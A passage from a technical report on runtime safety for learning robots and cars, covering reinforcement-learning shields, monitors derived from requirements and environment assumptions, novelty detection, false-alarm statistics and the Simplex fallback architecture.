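| The learner breaks a correct rule | The robot closes to 1.5 m on a dry floor, where it needs 2 m | Block the action and correct the learning |
| The rule is wrong | The robot keeps 2 m on a wet floor, where it needs 3 m | Correct the rule and the assumption about braking |
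| No rule covers the case | The robot learns to wait 30 cm behind a parked bed, where a nurse may step back | Decide what is acceptable and write a rule |

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) use the term "semantic gap" for a difference between the function people intended and the one they specified. Wrong and missing rules both fit this description. Rueß and Burton trace such gaps partly to unpredictable surroundings and partly to handing over decisions that used to depend on human intuition. For example, a nurse probably wouldn't need a written rule to avoid standing 30 cm behind a colleague.

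A rule can also be wrong by being too strict. On rubber flooring that lets the robot brake at 4 m/s², it needs only 1.5 m of clearance, so a rule that forbids it from getting that close is needlessly cautious. Getting that close is still dangerous on an ordinary dry floor.

The robot's record of successful deliveries can't show which case applies. People rarely stop suddenly in front of it, so a gap that is too short may cause no accidents for months. The developers should measure the braking on each floor before they relax the rule, and should not let the learner change it just because deliveries have succeeded.

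### How a shield works

One way to keep a learner from breaking a correct rule is to penalise unsafe actions during training. The learner then has a reason to avoid them but may still choose them. A shield blocks them instead. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how engineers build one for a system that learns by trial and error:

1. They define the unsafe states. For the delivery robot, this means touching the person ahead while it is moving.
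2. They build a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. It includes the speed, the gap and what the person might do, but leaves out details such as the robot's destination.
3. They treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game and work backwards from the unsafe states. A state is dangerous if, whatever the robot does, the opponent can force it into an unsafe state or one already marked as dangerous. They repeat this until they find no more dangerous states. The states left over form the "winning region".
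4. In operation, the shield permits only actions that keep the robot inside this region, whatever the surroundings do next.
5. They choose a fallback, such as braking, in case the robot leaves the region anyway.

On a dry floor, the edge of the winning region is a gap of 2 m at 2 m/s but only 0.75 m at 1 m/s, so the shield would let the robot come closer if it slowed down. This makes the shield less restrictive than a single minimum gap, while still accounting for consequences several steps ahead.

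The shield can intervene before or after the learner chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the learner's choice if it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing system, but the developers must credit the reward to the action the robot took, or the learner will associate that reward with the unsafe action.

Könighofer and colleagues tested a pre-shield on a simulated drone that had to deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded learner never collided, even in training, and learned the task much faster than the unshielded learner, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions.

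Where absolute safety cannot be achieved, engineers can build a shield that allows a small risk. In another simulation, wind could push the drone towards buildings. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way round the buildings, while shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% let it pass between them at a slightly greater distance. With these thresholds, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the strict one.

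Such thresholds are easy to misread. Könighofer and colleagues describe a case where one action carries a 10% risk of disaster and the limit is 10% over four steps. At each step, the shield checks whether the robot could stay within the limit from then on, and it always could. A learner that takes the risky action all four times has a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. Readers of a safety argument should check whether a figure like "10%" applies to each decision or to the whole mission.

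### What a shield cannot guarantee

The shield's guarantee applies only to the model used to prove it. If the engineers assumed braking at 2 m/s², the shield will approve a 2 m gap even on a wet floor where braking is weaker, and the proof will still be correct. Shielding can stop a learner from breaking a correct rule, but it will enforce a wrong rule too and does nothing where no rule exists. It also cannot ensure that the camera recognises a person.

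Building the model is therefore the hard part. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the model automatically, and users need not look at it. This works because the paper's environments are small computer-generated grids, where the program sets the chance of slipping on a tile at exactly 10%. No program specifies the chance of slipping in a real hospital corridor. According to *RECREG* (2026), classical shielding is limited to known environments or simple safety specifications.

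There may also be no safe action. If someone steps out 1 m in front of the robot while it is moving at full speed, no shield can prevent contact by braking. Engineers can't compute a shield for such a state, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement, if possible. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to check before deployment that a shield will always have a safe action available, although this check depends on the model too.

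A basic shield does not ensure that the robot completes its task, since a robot can avoid hitting anyone by staying at its charging station. On real machines, engineers may also have to accept less than a proof of safety. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) added a filter to a four-legged robot that had already learned to walk. The filter adjusts where the robot places its feet. It substantially reduced safety violations in cluttered surroundings, which is useful but does not rule them out.

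Several researchers have tried to let the shield learn as well. One mode of *RECREG* needs no model and estimates the danger of actions from experience. It guarantees that the estimate converges, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds from the robot's first day of operation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reviews methods that update the model from observations, and concludes that they can provide provable safety if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Such a guarantee would be hard to obtain for a corridor floor.

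*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lets software rewrite the rules. Its example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping then could cause an explosion. The engineers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

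In the new method, a checker detects the broken assumption and pauses the learner. The software weakens the assumption to fit what happened and tests whether a shield can still meet all the requirements. If not, it weakens the requirements too, and then builds a new shield. In simulated tests on the mine pump and a video game, learners with these shields followed the logical rules and earned close to the best possible reward.

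The method can correct wrong rules, which ordinary shields can't, and it leaves a readable record of what changed. But after a repair, "compliant" means compliant with the new rules. In the mine, people should decide in advance whether to accept a flood or risk an explosion. For the delivery robot, a developer could reasonably let software relax the delivery time on a wet floor, but not the stopping distance, because that would defeat the purpose of the shield.

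### Hybrid designs and end-to-end learning

How precisely developers can control a system's changes depends on how they build it. Sifakis and Harel compare two common approaches and find both inadequate. In model-based design, engineers write explicit models and rules, which they can analyse. But the engineers have to list the hazards in advance, and one list for autonomous vehicles has 176 types. In end-to-end learning, a neural network turns sensor data directly into control commands. Sifakis and Harel object that nobody can rigorously validate such a network or explain its decisions well enough for critical uses.

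Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid, with neural networks for perception and explicit models for decisions. Engineers can then verify functions such as collision avoidance separately. Because engineers can't verify the networks in the same way, Sifakis and Harel propose "relative verification", in which engineers prove the other parts correct assuming that the learned parts work. For the delivery robot, they could prove that it always keeps its stopping distance if perception measures the gap and the floor's grip correctly. Testers could also use the proof to see which measurements matter most.

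Sifakis and Harel acknowledge that parts which work separately may fail together, as when four cars at a four-way stop all wait for each other. They also know of no full application of the layered control they favour, only modest demonstrations.

The main argument for end-to-end learning is performance. Könighofer and colleagues, who work on formal guarantees, grant that neural networks can outperform every other method and can learn functions that people understand poorly. A hybrid also loses information when one component passes its output to the next. If the perception component outputs only a person's position and speed, the planner can't use the turn of the head that shows the person is about to stop. A network trained as a whole can use such cues, and may behave sensibly in situations for which no engineer wrote a rule.

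The two approaches overlap more in practice than the debate suggests. Sifakis and Harel count Waymo among the end-to-end developers, but Waymo kept its cars away from floods by changing their maps, which fits poorly with that classification.

The hybrid has a clear advantage for a system that changes after release. Its following gap is a number in the software, so developers can hold it constant, limit it or let the robot tune it. In an end-to-end network, the gap depends on millions of parameters, so training the robot to recognise beds better might also change how closely it follows them.

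A shield can reduce this disadvantage because it checks commands without needing to know how the network produced them. Sifakis and Harel describe such an arrangement, an extension of the older Simplex architecture, in which a trusted monitor hands control to a trusted backup. The monitor has to react while the backup can still stop the robot, so it needs its own reliable measurements of the gap and the grip. A developer who wants an end-to-end robot to learn safely therefore has to build part of a hybrid.

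## Writing requirements and assumptions that can be checked during operation

A monitor can only check a condition written precisely enough for software to evaluate. Engineers write most requirements for people, who fill in missing details without noticing. Turning the lane change assistant's rule about approaching cars into a monitor takes several decisions, even though the rule contains a number.

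### From a sentence to a monitor

Mauritz derives the function monitor for the assistant from its written requirements. The work has four steps.

Engineers decide which part of the system to check and where to read its inputs and outputs. Mauritz treats this part as a black box. For the 5 metres per second rule, a natural choice is the software that plans manoeuvres, which receives a list of surrounding vehicles and outputs a decision. The monitor then doesn't check the sensors that supply the list or the steering that carries out the decision, so engineers have to test those in other ways. They must also read inputs and outputs at the same points in the simulator and on the road, or results from one will not apply to the other.

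Reading an existing interface is safer than adding code to the planner. Carmakers leave little spare memory or processing time in a car's computers, and a change to certified code may require a new assessment.

The planner works with coordinates and velocities, while the requirement is about lanes and approaching vehicles. In every processing cycle, the monitor therefore translates the data into predicates that use the terms of the requirement. The translation may drop details, but it must never represent a safe situation and an unsafe one in the same way. If it rounded speed differences to whole numbers, 4.9 and 5.3 metres per second would both become 5, and the monitor could not distinguish a permitted lane change from a forbidden one.

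**Write the formula.** Mauritz splits a requirement into a condition and an action, and writes it in typed first-order logic. Every variable in this logic has a type, such as "vehicle" or "lane", which rules out meaningless statements about the speed of a lane. In this style, though not in Mauritz's own notation, the rule could become

$$\forall v{:}\mathrm{Vehicle}\;\big(\mathrm{behind}(v,e)\wedge\mathrm{inLeftLane}(v,e)\wedge \mathrm{speed}(v)-\mathrm{speed}(e)>5\big)\rightarrow\neg\,\mathrm{permitted}(\mathrm{startLeft})$$

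Here $e$ is the assistant's own car. For every vehicle $v$, if $v$ is behind $e$, in the lane to its left and more than 5 metres per second faster, then $e$ must not start moving left.

The formula makes it clear that the sentence is missing a distance. A car 300 metres back that is 6 metres per second faster needs 50 seconds to catch up, yet it blocks the lane change just as a car 20 metres back does. Someone has to decide whether that is intended. The rule also covers only the start of the manoeuvre, so the assistant has not broken it if the other car speeds up a second later.

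Mauritz's monitor works out the set of all permitted manoeuvres, rather than planning one itself, and checks whether the planner's choice is in the set. If the assistant's car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a car behind it in the left lane is travelling at 36, the monitor removes "start left" from the set and reports a violation if the planner chooses it anyway. If the car behind is travelling at 34 metres per second, "start left" stays in the set unless another rule forbids it. Mauritz recommends that engineers check the monitor's first results by hand, because the monitor can also contain mistakes.

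Like a shield, a monitor can work correctly and still enforce a rule that later proves wrong in use, and it depends on perception. "Every vehicle" in the formula covers only the vehicles on the planner's list, so if perception misses the approaching car, the monitor permits the lane change.

### Writing the assumptions into the requirement

Aniculaesei uses the example of a service robot to address a different weakness. The robot calculates the clear space it needs by adding its own braking distance to the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot reacts and brakes. In the first version of the example, the assumed maximum speed of obstacles was only a number in the algorithm, so a monitor for the rule "do not collide" could not warn of a faster obstacle until the robot was already too close to it.

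During hazard analysis, engineers ask how people and objects around the robot could behave so that the robot causes a collision. They then write the assumption that excludes this behaviour into the safety requirement. One requirement for a three-lane corridor is that if obstacles make illegal lane changes with a probability of at most 0.01, the robot avoids causing a collision with a probability of at least 0.99. An illegal change means jumping across two lanes at once. The robot causes a collision if it is still moving when an obstacle enters a small zone around it, so a person walking into a stationary robot does not count.

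Each assumption gets its own monitor, which compares the assumed value with what the robot's sensors measure. For obstacle speed, it checks

$$v_{\text{observed}} \le v_{\text{assumed}}$$

Engineers have to test this monitor as well as the robot. If the assumed maximum obstacle speed is 2, they can test the robot's behaviour with obstacles moving at 1, 1.5 and 2, and then test whether the monitor raises an alert at 2.5, 3 and 3.5.

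Probabilities are harder to monitor because nobody can observe them directly. Aniculaesei uses a relative frequency instead, measured over at most 200 seconds in one simulation. This is unreliable with few observations. If the true rate of illegal lane changes is 1%, there is an 18% chance of seeing at least one in 20 observations, and just one would make the measured rate 5%.

The proof and the monitor also use different quantities. The formula in the proof limits the chance that an illegal lane change ever happens during a run, while the monitor measures the share of observed lane decisions that are illegal. If each of 100 independent decisions has a 1% chance of being illegal, the chance of at least one illegal decision is about 63%. The monitor could therefore report no violation even though the assumption in the proof is false. Reviewers of such a requirement should check that the proof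 and the monitor use the same quantity.

### Four combinations of assumption and requirement

With both monitors running, a developer can compare their results.

| Assumption | Requirement | First explanation to consider | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Met | Normal operation | Count the run as evidence for this version |
| Holds | Violated | A fault in the system | Compare the software with the verified model, then look for a missing assumption |
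| Fails | Met | Luck, spare margin or a successful safe reaction | Find out which, and do not count the run as proof of safety in these conditions |
| Fails | Violated | A gap in the environment model | Correct the assumption and the design, or keep the system out of these conditions |

If the assumption holds, the proof from development applies and the system should meet its requirement. If the system still violates the requirement, the software may not match the model that the engineers verified, the monitor may have measured badly, or the proof may depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. The last case would arise if the delivery robot drove on a wet floor and its monitor checked the speed of people but not the grip of the floor. Aniculaesei acknowledges that no hazard analysis finds every hazard, so the list of assumptions is incomplete too.

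If the assumption fails, the proof no longer guarantees the requirement, though the robot may still stay safe. In an example from Aniculaesei, obstacles are assumed to move at most 2 distance units per step. An obstacle in the neighbouring lane moves at 3, so the monitor sends an alert and the robot starts to brake. A second obstacle, in the robot's own lane, then accelerates to 3 and later to 4, but the robot stops before the obstacle reaches it.

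The alert caused the braking, so the outcome was not luck, as it would have been if the robot had carried on and the second obstacle had happened to stay slow. The developer needs the record of the robot's reaction to tell these two cases apart. The engineers also have to include the braking in the model they verify, because otherwise the monitor changes the robot's behaviour in a way that the proof does not cover.

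In a variation of the example, the robot starts braking one step after the alert, when the second obstacle comes within its calculated stopping range, and is still moving when they collide. This is the combination in the table's last row, but the data from the moment of collision do not match that row. By then the second obstacle has slowed to 2 and the first has passed the robot, so the assumption monitor has returned to "true". A developer who compared only the two results at that moment would conclude that the system was faulty, and might spend weeks looking for a bug.

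The formula in the thesis would avoid this because it uses the highest speed observed since the start of the run. However, one child running past in the morning would then leave the assumption marked as failed for the rest of the day. The thesis's examples don't follow the formula, since the monitor recovers once the fast obstacles have gone. A sensible compromise is to keep a failure active for at least as long as the robot needs to react and stop, and to save the whole period in the field record.

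### The robot on a hospital ward

Aniculaesei evaluated the method on a real robot in iserveU, a German research project on transport robots for hospitals. The robot carried a package of medical materials from a waiting room to a coffee kitchen along one corridor of the Katharinenhospital in Stuttgart. Project staff played the nurses and visitors, which avoided insurance problems and did not disturb the ward.

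The robot's software was based on the assumption that no moving obstacle went faster than 0.2. The researchers varied the obstacles' actual maximum speed and the range of the robot's sensors, and ran each of nine combinations ten times.

| Highest obstacle speed | Sensor range | Did the robot violate its safety requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (assumption holds) | 1.5 | No |
| 0.25 | 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 | Yes, at every range |
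| 0.3 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 | Yes, at every range |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | No |

At the same sensor range, the robot violated the requirement less often at a speed of 0.25 than at 0.3. Increasing the range often reduced violations, and at a range of 1.6 there were none, even though the assumption had failed. A longer range may therefore provide spare margin, but it did not help in every case. Increasing the range from 1.3 to 1.4 at a speed of 0.3 did not reduce violations, and neither did increasing it from 1.2 to 1.4 at a speed of 0.25.

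These results are evidence that broken assumptions lead to unsafe behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the robot is safe when the assumption holds, because only one of the nine combinations tested that case. Ten runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate as high as 26%. The researchers chose the speeds themselves, so the trial could not show how often real nurses and visitors would break the assumption.

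People might constantly exceed the assumed speed limit of 0.2. The thesis's list of test cases gives no units, but if the speeds are in metres per second, 0.2 is far below an ordinary walking pace of more than 1. On a working ward, the monitor would then raise an alert nearly every time someone walked past. A useful assumption has to be true most of the time, and developers can check this by taking measurements at the site before they design the robot around the assumption.

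### The vehicle speed estimator

The second evaluation concerns a function that calculates the speed displayed on a car's dashboard. The function multiplies the wheels' rotation speed by the circumference of the tyres. Tyres deform as the car drives, so the function corrects its estimate of the circumference with satellite positioning (GPS) data when the data are good enough.

The requirement comes from a 2017 protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme. At real speeds between 50 and 120 km/h, the display may never be too low and may be at most 5 km/h too high:

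$$0 \le v_{\text{display}} - v_{\text{real}} \le 5\ \text{km/h}$$

A reading that is too low is the more dangerous error, because a driver or an assistance system may brake too gently or not at all.

Aniculaesei added four assumptions about the GPS signal, the slope of the road, and the car's forward and sideways acceleration. For example, at least 75% of the GPS data must be valid and have an error of no more than 0.15 metres per second. If so, the display must stay within its limits with a probability of at least 95%. The assumptions about GPS and slope concern the world outside the car. The acceleration values come from another component inside it, but a single component's environment includes the rest of the vehicle.

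A carmaker recorded two test drives and measured the real speed with a more accurate reference system. The plots of each drive cover about 1,000 seconds.

On the smooth drive, all four assumptions held and the display was between about 0.5 and 3 km/h too high. Some GPS readings exceeded the error limit, but too few to violate the 75% condition.

The second driver accelerated and braked hard. The assumption about forward acceleration failed for roughly the first 230 seconds. At about 50 seconds, the displayed speed fell 1 km/h below the actual speed, and the requirement monitor reported a violation. From about 60 seconds on, the displayed speed was between 0.5 and 3.5 km/h too high, which met the requirement even while the assumption was still failing.

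The violation was reported because the monitor's check left out the requirement's precondition. The Euro NCAP requirement does not apply below 50 km/h, but the monitor checked it when the car had stopped and its wheel sensors could not give a valid measurement. The result could be mistaken for a "fails, violated" case, which would suggest a gap in the environment model. A monitor needs the precondition as well as the assumption and the requirement, and the table of four combinations is useful only when all three are right.

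The acceleration figures also need correcting. The thesis limits forward acceleration to 0.001 metres per second squared and describes values of up to 0.0025 as abrupt. At 0.0025, a car would need about three hours to reach 100 km/h. The recorded car reached 180 km/h within 17 minutes, so the units must be wrong somewhere. The two plots may still separate gentle from hard driving, but a developer who copied the 0.001 limit into a monitor would get an alert whenever the car pulled away from a stop.

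Aniculaesei reports that the function was never validated in operation. When the project ended, the function was still waiting for a preliminary review by the certification authority. The evaluation therefore shows that engineers can derive these monitors and run them on realistic data, but not that they work in customers' cars.

### When nobody can specify a pedestrian

Developers can easily write formulas for speeds and distances, but it is hard to define a pedestrian that way. They therefore use three kinds of substitute requirement, each covering a different part of the problem.

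*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) requires that at least two different sensor sources consistently detect every object in the safety-relevant area around the car. A monitor can check this while the car is driving by comparing the objects found by a camera and a laser-based sensor, without a definition of a pedestrian.

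However, the check also passes if both sources miss the same person, because their lists still match. The requirement is therefore useful only to the extent that the sources' errors are independent. In the experimental setup of Aslam and colleagues, both perception components used the same type of neural network and took their distances from the laser-based sensor. A fault in the distance measurement would affect both lists in the same way.

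**Coverage of a data set.** Aniculaesei suggests that developers could treat the training data as the requirement for a learning component. They could then specify what the data should contain, as Ullrich and colleagues do, and count the examples. For instance, six postures, five kinds of light, four distances and three degrees of concealment give 360 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would make 36,000.

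Such a count covers only the features that someone listed. If the six postures don't include lying on the ground, as in the Clausthal car park trial, the data set can cover every listed feature and still lack an important case. The count also doesn't show that the network learned the right thing from the pictures. Aniculaesei adds that it is hard to explain why a data set is a good requirement without knowing what the rest of the system does. For example, a robot that stops for any obstacle may not need to recognise a person lying down, but a car that brakes only for recognised objects does.

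A developer can set a statistical target, for example that the perception system misses no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians within 30 metres. This directly limits the error that matters, but showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. Video frames of the same person aren't independent, so fifty of them don't count as fifty encounters.

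An average can also hide poor performance in a dangerous group of cases. Aslam and colleagues describe a 2016 accident in which Tesla's Autopilot, after successful tests over 200 million kilometres, failed to detect a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. Separate targets for darkness, glare or partly hidden people would reveal more than an average does, though each target needs its own data.

A car can't measure its own miss rate during operation, because it has no list of the people it failed to detect. Someone has to label a sample of the recordings or compare them with data from a better sensor. People may disagree about the labels, such as whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The miss rate is therefore a good measure for checking a software version over weeks, but a poor trigger for an immediate safe reaction.

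The three substitutes work best together, with data coverage checked before release, sensor consistency checked continuously during driving, and the miss rate measured on labelled samples. Developers can also make perception easier to specify by requiring only what the planner needs. For the lane change assistant, perception must report anything approaching in the left lane, from far enough away and with a known error in speed, which doesn't require a definition of "car".

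That requirement becomes an environment assumption for the planner. If the measured speed difference can be wrong by up to 1 metre per second, the monitor has to block the lane change when the measured difference is above 4 metres per second, instead of 5. To check that the error stays below 1 metre per second, the monitor needs a speed measurement that does not come from the same perception software.

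## Detecting unforeseen situations and reacting safely

Monitors that check written rules and assumptions help little when a car meets a situation nobody anticipated. The dependability cage therefore pairs the function monitor, which checks the car's behaviour, with the situation monitor, which checks whether the developers covered the situation.

The function monitor's result means little unless the situation monitor has also classified the scene as familiar. As Aslam and colleagues point out, the function monitor checks behaviour on the assumption that the surroundings match the specification. For example, the lane change assistant has a rule about fast cars approaching from behind. If a towed pickup sticks out into the left lane ahead, that rule still permits the lane change, and a monitor with no other rule reports no violation.

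### Comparing the scene with a stored set

In the original design, the situation monitor stores a simplified description of every scene the developers have tested. Software can describe a scene as a graph, with a node for each road user and a link for each relation, such as "ahead of" or "in the left lane". The monitor puts the graph into a standard form, so that the same scene always has the same description, and searches the stored descriptions for a match. If it finds none, it reports an unforeseen situation.

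How many scenes count as new then depends on how coarse the descriptions are. Almost every scene is new if they record every speed to a tenth of a metre per second, and almost none are if they only distinguish a few kinds of road. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes how Apollo 7.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, sorts traffic into 14 abstract scenes, such as following a lane, waiting at traffic lights and parking, with 80 possible transitions between them. These scenes work well for organising tests of a planner, but a situation monitor that stored only these 14 would probably have classed the towed pickup in Phoenix as ordinary lane following.

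Real traffic also contains road users who don't matter to the situation. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore looks for typical scenes within larger ones. For example, a typical scene with two cars in one lane and a third in the next still matches when a fourth car drives far behind them. This avoids many needless alarms, but it can miss a danger that comes from the extra road user.

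*What Did I Learn?* (2025) counts how often small patterns occurred in a planner's training data, and labels a scene "unknown" only if it contains none of them. Driving on a straight road is one of these patterns, so the method fails to label a straight road with a sofa on it as unknown. A safer rule would be to accept a scene as known only if the stored patterns account for every object near the car.

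There is a better test of coarseness than intuition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations within which a component's failure rate should be roughly constant. They applied this to a neural network that detects people in street images:

| Conditions | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65% |
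| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The network found only 5 of the 22 people in fog, a poor result that is not visible in the overall figure. If the 22 cases are independent, the true detection rate in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The network is very likely worse in fog, but the sample is too small to tell how much worse. The data included only one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it.

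Defining situations more narrowly reveals more weaknesses but leaves less evidence about each situation. A reasonable approach is to start with broad situations and split one only when the failure rates within it differ enough to change what the car should do.

Scene matching works better on recordings than in a moving car. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) combines images with map data and the vehicle's own state to find scenarios in 850 recorded 15-second drives, and reports high accuracy. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) proposes comparing graphs while the car drives, but concludes that this needs a more suitable comparison method.

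### Disagreement between camera and lidar

A car can also notice trouble without any memory of earlier scenes, by comparing what it perceives through its camera and through lidar, the laser-based distance sensor. Aslam and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. The monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.
2. It ignores objects outside the zone, because the sensors have different ranges and would disagree about distant objects all the time.
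3. It matches the remaining objects and compares their class, distance and dimensions.
4. If the differences exceed limits taken from the hazard analysis, it raises an alarm.

In 2024, Aslam and colleagues tested an earlier version of the cage in three laboratory scenarios with a stationary model car. To test the 2026 cage, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the Volkswagen's path in the Clausthal car park. The camera system classified the picture as a truck. The lidar system registered some points but did not classify them as any kind of vehicle. When the box came within the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop.

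Stopping was right, since there was a box in the road, but with only two systems to compare, the monitor could detect that something was wrong but not which system was wrong. The design calls for a majority vote that excludes a deviating system, which requires at least three systems.

### Unusual inputs and uncertain outputs

An anomaly detector looks for input that differs from the training data. One common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Developers train it on familiar scenes, so it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the original $x$ and the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$ serves as a novelty score:

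$$s(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert$$

A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The 2026 cage uses detectors of this kind as its situation monitor, called the "anomaly monitor". They can respond to unknown objects and to unusual behaviour, such as a cyclist riding on the back wheel or the actor lying in the Clausthal car park.

In the original design, the situation monitor compared the scene with tested situations, whereas an anomaly detector compares the image with training data. A tow truck, a pickup and a street are all familiar, so the detector may not flag their unusual arrangement. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that the limits of the operational design domain don't always match the limits of the data. For instance, a domain of "dry roads in daylight" includes low winter sun, but the training images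 may not.

The engineering company STTech, a partner in the project behind the 2026 cage, recommends looking directly for known causes of poor detection. Its *Verbundvorhaben SafeWahr* (2025) gives the example of unusual posture, which is especially critical when people are lying down. Developers learn more from an alarm that identifies the posture than from a high novelty score, but the method finds only causes that someone has listed. STTech reports that the method proved useful in numerous experiments but gives no detection rates.

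Developers can also use the perception system's own uncertainty, often by training several networks on the same data and comparing their answers. If one gives a 95% probability that a shape is a person and another gives 20%, the disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down. But networks that learned from the same incomplete data can all be confident and wrong. Few results have been published. Aslam and colleagues discussed uncertainty estimates in 2024 without reporting results, and STTech says such estimates made its monitors more trustworthy but gives no figures.

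No single method covers everything that can go wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of novelty detection, recommends that monitors also check the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model's response time and its outputs.

### Forecasting a violation

The detectors above respond to the present scene, but a forecast can give the car more time to react. In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) trained several types of neural network to predict safety metrics a few seconds ahead. One such metric was how far a taxiing aircraft will stray from the centreline. In simulated taxiing and driving, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which is designed for forecasting, predicted violations best and needed an acceptable amount of computing power.

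The forecast is a range, so developers have to choose how cautious the monitor should be. Suppose the limit is 1 metre from the centreline, the middle forecast is 0.7 metres, and there is a 10% chance of exceeding 1.1 metres. A monitor that uses the middle forecast does nothing, while a more cautious one that uses the 1.1-metre figure raises an alarm. The cautious monitor misses fewer violations but gives more false alarms.

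*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts failures from signals inside the driving software, including intermediate results from perception and planning. It varies the driving conditions in a simulator, records which runs end in a collision, and uses the results to update the monitor. Updating the monitor is useful when the driving software changes, because its internal signals may change too. But a developer would have to test and approve the updated monitor like any other new version.

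### Why most novelty alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows something new, and the detector catches 95% of new frames but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a million frames, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary frames | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All frames | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

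Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or about one in 106. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times 0.0001}{0.95\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0094$$

If the detector raises a false alarm on one ordinary frame in 100, a car processing ten frames a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one ordinary frame in 10,500.

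How much false alarms matter depends on how the car responds to them. A car that braked hard 105 times for nothing would be useless and probably dangerous. Saving data would do less harm, but someone would have to store the data and search it for the real discovery. The test vehicles in the project behind the 2026 cage produce about 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, so saving 100 metres of driving for each alarm would mean storing about 350 gigabytes for every real discovery.

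A second monitor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the comparison of camera and lidar had the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. If both monitors raised an alarm on the same frame, the chance of real novelty would rise from under 1% to about 47%. A car could reasonably record data after one alarm and slow down after two. However, glare might disturb both monitors at once, and the second alarm would then add much less evidence.

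Developers can also collect evidence over several frames. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks errors in the car's predictions of where other road users will go. Such a monitor might have detected the towed pickup, since Waymo's software incorrectly predicted where the pickup would go next.

The classical method, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total:

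$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest prediction error, $f$ is the likelihood of such an error in ordinary traffic, and $g$ is its likelihood in an abnormal situation. The total rises when the errors look abnormal and falls towards zero when they look ordinary. The monitor raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose that in an abnormal situation each error is three times as likely under $g$ as under $f$, which adds about 1.1 to the monitor's sum at each step. A threshold of 5 then triggers an alarm after five steps, and a threshold of 10 after ten. In theory, if errors are independent and $f$ is correct, false alarms with threshold $h$ are at least $e^h$ steps apart on average. At ten steps a second, this is at least about 15 seconds for a threshold of 5 and 37 minutes for a threshold of 10. The higher threshold therefore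 makes false alarms much rarer while delaying detection by half a second, although even one false alarm every 37 minutes is too many for emergency braking.

The formula needs a description of abnormal errors, which developers can't have for a situation they did not foresee. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured how much worse detection gets without one. The average detection delay grew from 8.2 to 12.4 steps, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable. At ten steps a second and 50 km/h, the car would travel almost 6 metres further before the alarm. The detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random abnormal case above a random ordinary one, fell from 0.95 to 0.895. That is still a good score, but AUROC doesn't account for how rare abnormal cases are, so a fleet operator can't tell from it how many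 alarms will be false.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

When an alarm calls for a reaction, something else has to take over from the suspect software. In Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, although nobody can fully verify it. When the system nears an unsafe state, a decision module switches to a simpler controller that performs less well but more predictably.

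The Simplex pattern suits systems that change after release. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 1998 paper that presents Simplex as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. Developers can replace the high-performance controller without proving the new one correct. A shield also allows this, but it corrects single actions instead of handing over control.

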